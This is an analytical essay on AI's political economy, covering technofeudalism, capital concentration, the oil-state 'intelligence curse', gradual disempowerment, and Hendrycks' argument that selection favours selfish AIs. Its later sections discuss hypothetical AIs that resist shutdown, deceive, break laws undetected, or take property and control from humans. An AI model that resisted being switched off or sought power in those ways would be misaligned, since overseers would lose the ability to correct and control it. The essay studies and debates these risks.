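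Varoufakis concedes that landlords, monopolists and banks have always collected rent under capitalism, and that the big technology companies invest as ruthlessly as Ford once did. But he denies that a search result is a commodity, because Google doesn't make it for sale. That is true, but Google does sell the advertisements beside it, much as television stations sell theirs. His case therefore depends on the difference between broadcasting to a crowd and adapting to one person through constant interaction.

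Another critic, whom Varoufakis names only as Snow, objects that users are not serfs because they can leave a platform and often do. Varoufakis replies that a formal right to leave doesn't prove much, since Marx thought that workers under capitalism were also formally free but unfree in reality. This is reasonable, but it makes users look like Marx's wage workers, which is closer to Morozov's view than to Varoufakis's. His argument about competition is stronger. Feudal lords were rivals too, and sometimes poached each other's peasants by offering better terms, so fierce rivalry between platforms doesn't show that they are in a normal market. He adds that TikTok's success against Instagram was nothing like Toyota's victory over General Motors, which came from lower prices and higher quality. But many people may have preferred TikTok's videos, which would also be a victory through quality.

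The French economist Cédric Durand, the other main theorist of technofeudalism, is more cautious. The Marxism Research Network notes that he speaks only of a "technofeudal hypothesis". *Scouting capital's frontiers* (Durand, 2022) answered Morozov by stressing how socially regressive digital capitalism is, and how much it depends on selling access. Someone who rents software or streams films, for example, keeps nothing when the payments stop. This resembles a tenancy, but people already rented flats under capitalism long before the internet. *Where is Digital Technology Taking Us?* (Durand, 2025) responds in part to a political objection from the left, Frédéric Lordon's fear that attacking techno-feudalism distracts people from breaking with capitalism itself.

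A forecast about AI doesn't have to settle where capitalism ends. Morozov himself allows the weaker claim that particular features of feudalism are returning, and thinks it is clearer than announcing a whole new system. Unaccountable private power is one such feature. The Washington Post's *It's hard to read this book and deny its power* (2024), a review of Varoufakis's book, mentions online platform workers who lose their accounts without explanation or for reasons unrelated to their work, as happened when platforms left Russia in 2022.

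### What would the land be?

Computing power is one candidate for the land in the feudal analogy. Varoufakis (2026), in *Can we escape AI slavery?*, argues that any start-up with serious ambitions in AI needs the infrastructure of a few giant cloud companies, which gives those companies great influence over its cost and direction. The start-ups are more like vassals than serfs, since the dependence is between businesses.

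The AI assistant is another candidate for the lord's land. Varoufakis expects a successor to Alexa to remember years of a person's conversation, keep them company, and become so important that changing to a rival would feel like a divorce. He thinks companies will need this attachment because they can't rely on selling access to AI models. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a free service that he considers no worse than ChatGPT, and he concludes that a start-up could destroy the profits from AI subscriptions overnight. The big companies could still rely on subscriptions if their best models stayed well ahead of the free ones. But he is right that models are a poor match for land, because somebody could copy them and give them away, which was impossible with a lord's fields. Data centres are a better match because they cost enormous sums to build.

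The American urban theorist Joel Kotkin focuses more on political power. His *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (spiked, October 2026) compares the heads of technology companies to barons and elected politicians to King John of England. He points out that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each "worth more" than Italy or Canada, and that the existing technology giants largely own many of the big AI companies. He expects the giants to stay on top even after the stock market bubble bursts. The comparison with countries is weak evidence, because such comparisons usually set a company's market value, which reflects investors' estimate of all its future profits, against what a country produces in one year.

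The comparison with King John also creates a problem for Kotkin's claim that no modern Magna Carta is in prospect. In 1215 the barons forced John to accept Magna Carta, which limited what the king could do to them and gave most peasants very little. If the companies are the barons, a modern Magna Carta would protect them from the government. A stronger king would do more to protect the public from the barons, and Kotkin says that the companies fear a strong executive.

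He also reports that some chief executives go along with their employees' politics because they fear the employees. So these barons still need skilled people, but they would not if AI could do all the work.

### Why the ranks might become permanent

Some writers expect full automation to make people's places in society permanent. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses one such argument from the blog No Set Gauge. AI would replace entrepreneurs as well as workers, so nobody could get rich by starting a business. Everyone would have equally good AI investment advice and earn the same return, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate and people would keep the rank they held at the time of full automation. A family might owe its position to an uncle who had worked at OpenAI, much as a feudal family might owe its own to an ancestor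 who had fought in a famous battle.

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, go further. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, think that the gaps would keep growing. Their argument has five premises, although they leave much of the last one unstated:

1. AI and robots will be able to replace human labour in producing everything people value.
2. Almost all income will then go to the owners of capital.
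3. A small minority already owns most capital, and the rich save more and earn higher returns.
4. The processes that used to create new fortunes and break up old ones will mostly stop.
5. Humans will keep their property, and governments will not redistribute much of it.

It follows that nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the start and saved the most, or to their heirs.

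The first two premises concern how much capital depends on labour. The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that the rich save more and earn higher returns, which tends to make inequality grow indefinitely unless wars or spendthrift heirs interrupt it. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers to use it. A third hammer is little use to a person with two hands, so as capital builds up, each unit earns less and wages rise. They compare owners of capital to owners of oases in a desert. One owner can make money by digging a new well, but if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls. A review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies supports this view, at least for the United States, and owners of capital in developed countries have historically received only 20% to 40% of income. But a robot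 that can do any job needs no worker to use it, so robots would stay useful as they multiplied, and the owners' share of income would rise towards 100%.

Income inequality would then resemble wealth inequality, which is much greater. The Gini coefficient runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For shares in public companies it is probably well over 0.9, since the richest 1% of households own 54% of them and the poorer half own 1%. Many Americans own little apart from a house, which Trammell and Patel consider almost uniquely unsuited to benefit from automation. They suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South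 Africa in 2014.

The gap in wealth would keep growing if people saved at different rates, for the same reason that thrifty AIs could catch up with humans who spent half their income. If one family reinvests 90% of its income and another reinvests half, both at a 10% return, the ratio between their fortunes doubles about every 19 years. The rich can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. Private firms' share of corporate capital in the United States has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

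Until now, founders of new companies have often overtaken the heirs to old fortunes. If AI systems found the companies instead, the profits will go to whoever owns those systems. A family that squandered its fortune could never earn it back. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones by bringing modern equipment to workers who produced little without it. With labour no longer scarce, a country's income per person would depend mainly on how much capital it had at the start. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income.

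In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives eight reasons to doubt that wealth rankings would become permanent. Large families can divide a fortune until each share is unremarkable, although this would have little effect if some rich families had few children. Alexander thinks government action is more likely, because voters who tolerate billionaires while the economy needs them may be less tolerant of immortal billionaires who do nothing.

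In Trammell and Patel's account, the hierarchy looks feudal but comes from saving, investment returns and inheritance, so it doesn't require AI to be scarce, as land was. This difference matters for tax policy. A government can tax land heavily without reducing the amount of it or driving it abroad, but people can respond to a heavy tax on capital by saving less or moving their capital to another country.

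### Would people still work, and would owners still own?

Ben Thompson replied to Trammell and Patel in *AI and the Human Condition*, published in January 2026 in Stratechery, his newsletter about technology companies. He thinks people will keep finding work. In 1810, 81% of American workers were in agriculture, and two centuries later only 1% were, but the rest moved into better-paid jobs that nobody could have imagined beforehand. This is good evidence that people underestimate new kinds of work, but weaker evidence about AI, because farm workers moved to jobs that machines could not yet do, and Trammell and Patel are asking what happens when no such jobs remain.

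Thompson's better argument is that people want other people. He expects them to prefer human podcasters, artists and lovers even if machines become technically superior, and he thinks cheap AI art will make human art more valuable. Trammell and Patel accept that some people may keep working. Their argument requires only that most buyers will accept a machine's version when it is much cheaper. The two sides therefore disagree about how much of their income people will spend on human work. If the owners of capital spent 30% of their income on it, workers would have a substantial income. But in Trammell and Patel's account, the owners who end up richest are those who save almost everything, so they would spend little on human work.

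Thompson also asks why ownership would matter if AI could give everyone whatever they wanted. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answers a similar argument about free markets by saying that low prices do not feed someone who has no income. He adds that in such a rich world a very small tax could keep everyone in great comfort. On that view, governments would need high taxes on capital only to limit inequality itself or the political power that great wealth can buy.

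Thompson and Mowshowitz are more doubtful that humans will keep their property. Thompson finds it odd that such a capable AI would still obey people and respect the property laws of 2025, and he thinks it more realistic that humans would lose control of it. Mowshowitz accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from all their assumptions, stated and unstated, but he sees no reason to assume that humans would remain the main owners of capital or make their own decisions about it. He expects AIs to end up with nearly all property if the law lets them own it, because they will be better investors. He thinks forbidding them to own it would make an economy in which AIs do all the business very hard to run. Once AIs hold most of the wealth, they might also respect each other's property and confiscate what humans have left.

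Trammell and Patel say that they only want to explore what follows from Piketty's model once AI makes growth depend on capital, which is a fair defence. Their conclusion applies only if AIs serve their owners and courts still enforce human property rights. The feudal comparison has the same limit, because land has no aims, whereas autonomous AI might stop obeying its owners. If it did, it would make little difference who had owned the shares.

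### Taxes, public ownership and licences

The feudal comparison appeals to people who agree on little else, so their remedies differ. Morozov found it among Marxists, free-market economists and conservatives, and noted that some on the radical right would welcome a new feudalism. Varoufakis was surprised that Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, had embraced his book.

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances. They admit that this would slow growth, because growth would depend on saving. The tax would also have to be global, because new investment would otherwise go to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax, so all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, the country with the lower tax would have twice as much of the investor's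 capital after about a decade. At a 100% return, this would take less than a year. A tax haven that attracted enough robot factories might outgrow the rest of the world and become too powerful to punish.

A tax also requires governments to keep answering to voters whose work they no longer need. Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power because they could still do a lot of damage, for example with biological weapons. One reader replied that such weapons threaten people far more than a state run by machines. That seems right, and the threat would give such a state a reason to watch its citizens more closely.

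Others would give the public part ownership of AI. An essay in The New Republic calls feudalism the "closest historical analogue" to the displacement of workers by AI, and argues that those workers should become owners of the capital that replaced them. It describes a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders to move 50% of the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund that would pay every American a dividend. Alexander would rather limit investors' profits in advance, as OpenAI once did by capping their returns at 100 times their investment.

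Breaking up large companies is a natural remedy if the lords are platforms that people can't easily leave. It would do much less about the inequality that worries Trammell and Patel. They point out that two firms produce 60% to 80% of America's carrots and that this hardly affects income inequality. In the future they describe, a hundred competing AI companies with the same few shareholders would be little better than one. They even mention a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to merge the leading AI projects into a few publicly traded companies, or a single monopoly, regulated like utilities, so that ordinary investors could buy shares.

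The software engineer Ian Duncan (2026), in *Who Owns the Machines?*, uses the comparison to argue against regulation. He thinks a handful of companies are using fear of AI to lock everyone else out of it, and one of his headings is "Techno-feudalism by statute". The phrase fits a licensing system in which only approved companies could train powerful models. A licence would resemble a royal grant of land, because its holder could rely on the law to keep others out. In the Marxist sense, that would be more feudal than Amazon's hold over its customers, which depends mostly on convenience and habit.

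Whether licensing would be justified despite this drawback depends on how dangerous unlicensed AI would be. Duncan considers human extinction by AI about as unlikely as a planet-killing asteroid. He worries much more about cheap, AI-assisted attacks on power grids and water systems, where old equipment often accepts commands from anyone who can connect to it. If he is right about extinction, the strongest argument for licensing becomes much weaker. But a licence that kept the most capable hacking models away from most people could reduce the attacks he fears, as long as equally capable models were not already free to download.

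## Governments that no longer depend on their people: the oil-state comparison

Most remedies for a feudal future rely on a government that taxes the owners of AI and spends the money on everyone else. Several writers doubt that governments would keep doing this. They think governments look after their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that a government that could get labour, revenue and military force from AI would have much less reason to look after them. Their main example is the state funded mainly by oil.

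### How oil money changes a government

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government relies largely on rents, meaning payments that far exceed the cost of extracting a resource. Foreign buyers pay the rents, the money goes straight to the government, and the industry employs few citizens. At times, oil has supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Libya and several of their neighbours. The resource curse is the claim that such wealth tends to leave a country with slower growth, more civil war or less democracy. The claim about democracy matters most for the comparison with AI.

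Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, describes several ways it could. A government with oil money can tax its people lightly or not at all, and people who pay little tax are less likely to demand a say in what the government does. The government can also buy support through public spending, and pay for more police and soldiers in case that fails. Economic growth from oil may also fail to bring the social and cultural changes that tend to produce democracy.

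Historians of early modern England and France have argued that people demanded representation when their kings tried to raise taxes. But the political scientist John Waterbury, whom Ross quotes, saw little sign of this in the Middle East, where harsh taxes had led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy. A government's need for taxes may therefore give people some leverage without leading them to demand elections.

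### The intelligence curse

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) apply this theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly any job a person can. They think AGI will resemble coal or oil more than the plough or the steam engine. In their view, it will take immense capital to build, a few companies and states will control it, and those who live on its income will not need other people for revenue.

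The argument starts with why states and companies treat people well now. Schools, roads and fair courts make workers more productive, so the state can collect more tax. Silicon Valley firms pay high salaries, serve free meals and even do employees' laundry because they have badly needed programmers. If AI can do the same work for less, this spending no longer brings a return, so states and companies will cut it. People without wages will have little bargaining power to stop them.

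A government that gains nothing from educated workers has less reason to pay for schools. A common reply is that people will always want human teachers, and Drago and Laine accept that parents may want them, but somebody still has to fund the schools where they teach.

They expect the curse to be stronger with AI than with oil. An oil state still needs people to run its ministries and serve in its army. Its rulers also know that the oil will run out, which gives them a reason to develop other industries, as Saudi Arabia is now trying to do. AI could take over the ministries and the army too, and it won't run out. An earlier essay that became part of the series similarly argues that a strike in an important industry or the threat of a coup worries a government because its power depends on the people involved. At best, the essay predicts a much richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone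 lives well but hardly anyone can change the wider world.

But oil states don't all treat their people alike. Drago and Laine quote a comparison by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income between 1995 and 2014, at slightly over $8,000 a person. Each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept the money, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think rulers build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt, as Oman's ruler did. Drago and Laine doubt that such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones, which could spot and defeat nearly any uprising. They may be right, but then the argument depends at least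 as much on AI's military uses as on taxes.

### Economies, cultures and states

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) uses the oil state as one example in a broader argument that humanity could lose its influence even if no AI seized power and every AI system did what its users asked. The paper argues that economies, cultures and states have served people fairly well because none of them could run without people. It extends the word "alignment" to these systems, so an economy is aligned to the degree that it gives people what they want.

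Today, people do most of the work and most of the buying. In the United States, about 60% of GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. An office worker can buy coffee because her employer pays her, and farmers, shippers and baristas provide it because customers like her have money. If employers replace her and most other workers with AI, the coffee will have fewer customers and its producers will have less reason to supply it. An employer who wanted to keep people in charge might lose business to faster competitors who didn't. People might still live comfortably on dividends or state benefits while their share of all spending shrank. In a worse case, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until people could no longer afford necessities.

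The argument about culture treats songs, beliefs and customs as things that compete to spread from mind to mind. Until now they have needed human minds, so a belief that ruined the communities holding it usually died out with them. AI systems can write, recommend and read, so a harmful belief might in future spread among machines whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and occasionally hostile persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data for later models. With a few lines of prompting, users could then bring out similar behaviour in Llama 3.1, a model from a different company. The case shows that machines can pass on a cultural pattern, but Sydney spread largely because people found it fascinating, so it doesn't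 show that machines can do this without human interest.

States have needed people to pay taxes, run the administration and fight. Kulveit and colleagues cite Charles Tilly's argument that this need pushed states to become more responsive. A state that wanted skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They use rentier states as an example of what happens when the need weakens.

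Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these systems can run in both directions. The state might correct for an economy that stopped paying people by taxing AI companies, but those companies could also influence the state, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their profits to sway both governments and public attitudes. People who live on state benefits instead of wages no longer fund the state, so redistribution would also reduce their leverage over it and increase its leverage over them. Laws to protect human culture from AI would similarly give officials more power over what people read and believe.

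*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people slowly lose influence. This is a real weakness, because mass unemployment could lead to strikes, riots or a new government while people still had enough power to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that each step will benefit whoever takes it, so people may not unite against the process until late. A company may well benefit from automating its accounts department, but the accountants who lose their jobs probably won't, so they might resist earlier.

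### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

Even a dictator with plenty of oil money needs soldiers and police. According to Kulveit and colleagues, this dependence limits governments in two ways. A government can't do too much harm to the part of the population that its soldiers and police come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would weaken both limits and make it harder for the public to revolt as a last resort.

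A shortage of staff also limits governments. American law lets the government buy a good deal of personal data from companies without a warrant, but no agency has enough people to go through all of it. AI could do this cheaply. The United States has roughly 100 million surveillance cameras. If a model examined one frame from each camera every ten seconds, and each frame came to 1,000 tokens (the units of data by which AI companies charge), a year of this would cost about $32 billion at 10 cents per million tokens. If the price fell tenfold each year, the annual cost would be about $300 million two years later.

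Whether AI soldiers and clerks would refuse any orders depends on whom their developers train them to obey. In early 2026, the AI company Anthropic refused to lift its restrictions on using its models for mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the US Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. The department had a reasonable case for not buying from Anthropic, since an army can't rely on a supplier that might cut it off during a war. But the designation also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies that work for the department. Even if a few leading companies held out, a government might only have to wait for a free model that was good enough for the job.

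Thousands of human soldiers can each judge an order for themselves, whereas a company or a ministry would decide in advance which orders all the systems in an AI army refuse. An AI army that obeyed its commander in everything would count as well aligned, but under a tyrant it would be extremely dangerous to the public. An army trained to reject unlawful orders would be safer, provided the developer chose good rules and the training worked.

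Soldiers' discretion has not always protected the public either. Armies have overthrown elected governments as well as dictators, and many soldiers have fired on crowds when ordered to. AI forces that obeyed only lawful orders might make coups harder. But the argument requires only that rulers have always had to consider that their soldiers might refuse.

### Does oil make governments less democratic?

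Ross tested the claim about oil with data on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He scored each country from 0 to 10 for democracy and measured its exports of oil, gas and coal as a share of GDP. He checked whether countries with larger fuel exports were less democratic five years later, allowing for income, religion, OECD membership and each country's initial democracy score. A country as reliant on oil as Angola or Kuwait, where fuel exports came to about 45% of GDP, would score about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect. Farm exports did not, which fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of the income goes to private producers.

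Most of this evidence comes from comparing different countries, and Kuwait differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. A stricter test compares each country only with its own past. Ross reports in a footnote that when he tried this, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant. Haber and Menaldo (2011) did the same with data going back to 1800 and found no resource curse. They also looked at 53 countries that relied on natural resources and judged that 45 had either benefited politically or been unaffected.

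Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and concluded that each side was partly right. Until 1918, no country produced even $100 worth of oil per person in a year. A handful of international companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or negotiated better terms. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil production became democratic at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, countries without it became democratic at more than twice the rate of countries with it. Andersen and Ross point out that the progress of the 53 countries proves little on its own, because countries without oil made much more.

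Lall filled the gaps in the data with statistical estimates, reanalysed it, and also found that oil had a negative effect that began only after the nationalisations. But O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used several other methods and found no robust long-run effect on any of three measures of democracy and freedom, so the dispute remains unresolved.

If oil money keeps governments undemocratic, they should become more democratic as it runs out. Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022), in *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, studied 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some would probably have become so anyway, but relative to the general trend among these countries, they had still become about 9 percentage points more democratic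 after 15 years, and about 13 points if they peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive, which is largely consistent with the theory. Even so, these countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil.

Together, these studies make it likely that oil has had a moderate effect on democracy since about 1980 because governments gained control of the oil income. Private companies now collect most of the income from AI, as they once did from oil, and most governments still rely heavily on other taxpayers. The oil-state problem would become more serious if governments took over the AI companies or came to depend mainly on taxes from them. Keeping the profits private would avoid that problem, but the companies' owners might then have as much influence over everyone else as the feudal comparison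 suggests.

### What Norway shows

Norway gets about 30% of its government revenue from oil and is one of the world's most successful democracies. It invests its oil money in a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. Drago and Laine quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who doubts that other countries can easily copy this. When Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905 and had working courts, an active press and little corruption.

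Other evidence suggests that the order of events matters. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which Drago and Laine cite, found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this decline. National wealth also seems to protect democracy. Ross estimated the effect on a country of 20 million people of finding a field that produced $10 billion of oil a year. The country would lose 0.93 points on his ten-point scale if its income were $800 a person, but only 0.16 if it were $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

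This is reassuring for rich democracies only up to a point, because Norwegians still do nearly all the country's work, pay most of the other 70% of government revenue and serve in its army. Norway shows that good institutions can survive a large windfall, but not that they could survive if the state no longer needed people at all, a position no country has ever been in.

Norway also shows that a warning sign Drago and Laine propose, based on where governments get their revenue, isn't reliable on its own. They say the intelligence curse will be taking hold when governments' income looks less like that of the average OECD country, where taxes on companies made up 11.5% of revenue in 2022, and more like that of Norway, Saudi Arabia (75% from oil) or the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third from mining). But Norway and the Congo rely on their resources to about the same degree and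 treat their people very differently.

### Votes, and what people value

One objection is that people in democracies would keep the vote even if they lost their jobs. The treatment of retired people offers some support for this, since they do little paid work and rarely serve in the army, but elected governments spend heavily on their pensions and health care, partly because so many of them vote. However, pensioners have never had to rely on their votes alone, because their children work and serve, and most workers expect to retire one day.

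Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less. Politicians might rely on AI to advise them and to draft and carry out laws, until even they had little influence over the result. A government that didn't need its citizens would also lose less by restricting their rights. How likely this is remains very uncertain. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers the collapse of democratic institutions under AGI a tail risk (unlikely but very bad) and thinks AI might instead bring great abundance and unprecedented freedom.

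The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who works on AI safety, rejects the idea that market forces will drive people to give up control. In *All Watched Over* (2026), he writes that "the economy is ultimately about what humans value". Gold, for example, is valuable largely because other people value it. Barak worries that a few companies, or AI itself, could end up with most of the power if nobody acts. But he thinks people and their legislators can still choose to trade some efficiency for freedom.

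Barak's economic point is weaker than his political one. As in Mowshowitz's reply about low prices, what people value counts for little in a market if they have no income. Drago and Laine expect the owners of AI to direct production towards their own goals, such as colonising Mars, while most other people lose their influence as consumers. Such an economy would still serve what humans value, but only a few humans, and if AIs could own property, it might not serve even those few. Barak's political point depends on people making the choice while governments still need them.

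One reader of *Gradual Disempowerment* raised a good objection to its account of culture. The court of Louis XVI read Voltaire, despite his hostile opinions, because no writer who flattered the aristocracy was nearly as witty. With AI, wit would no longer be scarce. Even if only 1% of AI-written work took humanity's side, it could be about as entertaining as the rest, and people who preferred it could read that. This makes AI less likely to talk people into giving up power, though it wouldn't stop machines from developing their own culture.

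### Strong institutions, limits on AI, or shared power

Drago and Laine see two main ways to break a resource curse. A country can build institutions strong enough to manage the money for everyone's benefit, as Norway did, or it can develop an economy in which human work remains important. They admit that AI will make the second harder, since governments will have less reason to develop other industries if AI never runs out.

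Kulveit and colleagues would start by measuring the problem, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour's and capital's. They suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting AI ownership of assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They also propose AI delegates to represent people's interests in dealings too fast for humans to follow. They regard the limits on AI mostly as stopgaps, because companies would have a strong incentive to evade costly rules, and countries that adopted them alone might fall behind those that didn't. In their view, nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

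Barak wants to spread AI's power widely, so that no company, government or AI has a monopoly on intelligence. He distrusts proposals to restrict AI to a few trusted hands for safety's sake. He points out that there were real Soviet spies in America during the McCarthy period, but that rooting them out was not worth the loss of liberty. Kulveit and colleagues' rules would need a fairly strong state to enforce them, which is part of what Barak fears. But wide access to AI would not by itself restrain a government, because the government could use the same models and would already have the police and the army.

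The evidence from oil also bears on how to share the profits of AI. If the government controlled the fund of AI shares that Senator Sanders has proposed, it could have the kind of income that oil states gained through nationalisation. If citizens owned the shares themselves, a government that wanted the money would have to tax them, and so would keep one of its reasons to listen to them. But a government with an obedient AI army could take the shares back, so deciding who can command such an army and which orders it must refuse would be more urgent than deciding who owns the shares.

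## AI development as natural selection

Unlike the aristocracy, the feudal estate and the oil state, natural selection has no ruler. A species can change completely over thousands of generations without anyone intending it. Some researchers expect AI to change in the same way, so that its character will depend much more on which systems spread than on what their developers intended.

The best-known version of this argument is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. He thinks competition between companies and between armies will favour the AIs that are best at spreading, and that these will tend to be selfish even if nobody designs them to be.

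### From three conditions to selfish machines

His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Natural selection takes place in any population with variation, retention and differential fitness.
2. AI development has all three.
3. Natural selection tends to favour selfish traits.
4. Competition will weaken people's efforts to favour other traits.
5. Therefore the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish.

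The three conditions come from the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin. Individuals must differ (variation), later individuals must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread more than others (differential fitness). Things without genes can also meet these conditions, and Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Microsoft's Internet Explorer dominated until many websites stopped working properly in it, and users moved to browsers such as Google's Chrome. Microsoft issued the last version of Explorer in 2022, and its replacement, Edge, runs on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread into a rival's product.

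| In biology | In AI development, according to Hendrycks |
|---|---|
| Organism | An AI model or agent |
| Inheritance | Copying, modifying an earlier version, reusing its design or training data, imitating its behaviour |
| Fitness | How widely the system spreads |
| Environment | Companies and armies under pressure to adopt whatever works best |

The analogy is weakest on inheritance, because developers often train a new model from scratch. Hendrycks still counts this as retention, since developers reuse the architectures and datasets that worked last time. He argues that selection needs only resemblance, not reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* reports simulations in which populations evolve although their members never reproduce. That work is theoretical and mainly about the origin of life, but it suggests that his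 claim is coherent.

"Selfish" here describes behaviour and doesn't imply bad intent. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite, makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat both. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. A gene that made lions kind to all cubs would soon disappear, since its carriers would have fewer cubs of their own.

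Hendrycks expects competition to select among AI systems in a similar way. Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a competitor tells its own agent never to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few more profitable things, so other companies will copy it. Or suppose a firm has two AI systems, one easy to switch off and the other built into everything the firm does. When the firm cuts costs, it will keep the second, whether or not that system has any desire to survive.

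*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) restates the argument and defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By that definition, an AI behaves selfishly if it helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that is harder to understand, even if they asked it to. The definition is too broad for selfishness alone to be very alarming, because it might also cover a spreadsheet that displaced a bookkeeper. The argument is worrying only if selection favours deception, power-seeking or resistance to being switched off.

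Plenty of animals do help each other. Vampire bats, for example, regurgitate blood for members of their group that have failed to feed. Hendrycks considers the usual explanations for such behaviour and argues that none of them would protect people from AIs:

- Animals that meet repeatedly can gain by returning favours. AIs far more capable than people would gain little from people's favours.
- A gene for helping relatives can spread if the benefit to the relative, multiplied by the degree of relatedness, exceeds the cost to the helper. Humans and AIs share no genes, so no benefit would be large enough. AIs might be closely related to each other, and would then favour their own kind.
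- Groups whose members cooperate can beat groups whose members don't. But if people contributed nothing, a group of AIs would do better without them.

Hendrycks also considers the hope that more intelligent AIs will be more moral. This would keep people safe only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AIs act on them. He thinks each of these is possible, but that relying on all three would be reckless.

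The point about favours applies only once AIs no longer need people. As long as humans run the power stations and chip factories, an AI has much to gain from cooperating with them.

### How much of this is an analogy?

If AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, it undergoes natural selection in the full sense, as bacteria do, even though AIs lack DNA and don't mate. This part of the argument applies a general theory to a new case, and the only way to resist it is to show that AI fails one of the conditions.

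Hendrycks supports this part with the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of any trait changes from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(wΔz) / w̄

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, w is the number of successors it leaves, and a bar marks an average. The first term is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more successors. The second term measures how much successors differ from their predecessors.

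Suppose five out of ten AI systems resist being switched off. If companies make three copies of each resister and one copy of each of the others, the next generation will have 15 resisters out of 20, and their share will rise from 50% to 75%. If companies dislike resisters and reverse these rates, the share will fall to 25%. It will also fall to 25% if companies copy resisters at the higher rate but engineers then retrain ten of the 15 copies to accept being switched off. The equation holds in all three cases, so it is no reason to expect the first without evidence of which systems people will copy and how engineers will change them.

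The argument therefore relies on analogy in its third premise, that selection tends to favour selfishness. This premise generalises from wild animals to AI, so a difference between the two can defeat it. In Bartha's terms, the question is whether the causes that make selfishness advantageous among lions also operate on AI systems.

### Dogs, cats and feral machines

*The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich, argues that selection among AI systems doesn't favor selfishness, at least so far. The paper notes that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, since dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs leave more puppies than others. But people often killed dogs that attacked humans, or kept them from breeding, and this selection made many breeds meek and obedient rather than selfish.

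Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing the meaning of "natural selection" halfway through his argument. He shows that AI undergoes selection in a broad sense that includes breeding, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where nobody chooses. In an appendix, Hendrycks justifies ignoring the difference because it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich agree that it doesn't affect whether the conditions for selection hold, but they argue that it greatly affects which traits will spread. They are right, so the third premise doesn't follow from the first two.

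Biologists usually call a population domesticated if humans control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most of them choose their own mates. Animals that escape this control become feral. Boudry and Friederich considered the AI systems of their time domesticated by this test, because people decided which ones to develop, release or withdraw. For example, people developed GPT-5, rather than it evolving from slightly different copies of GPT-4 that competed with other models in the wild.

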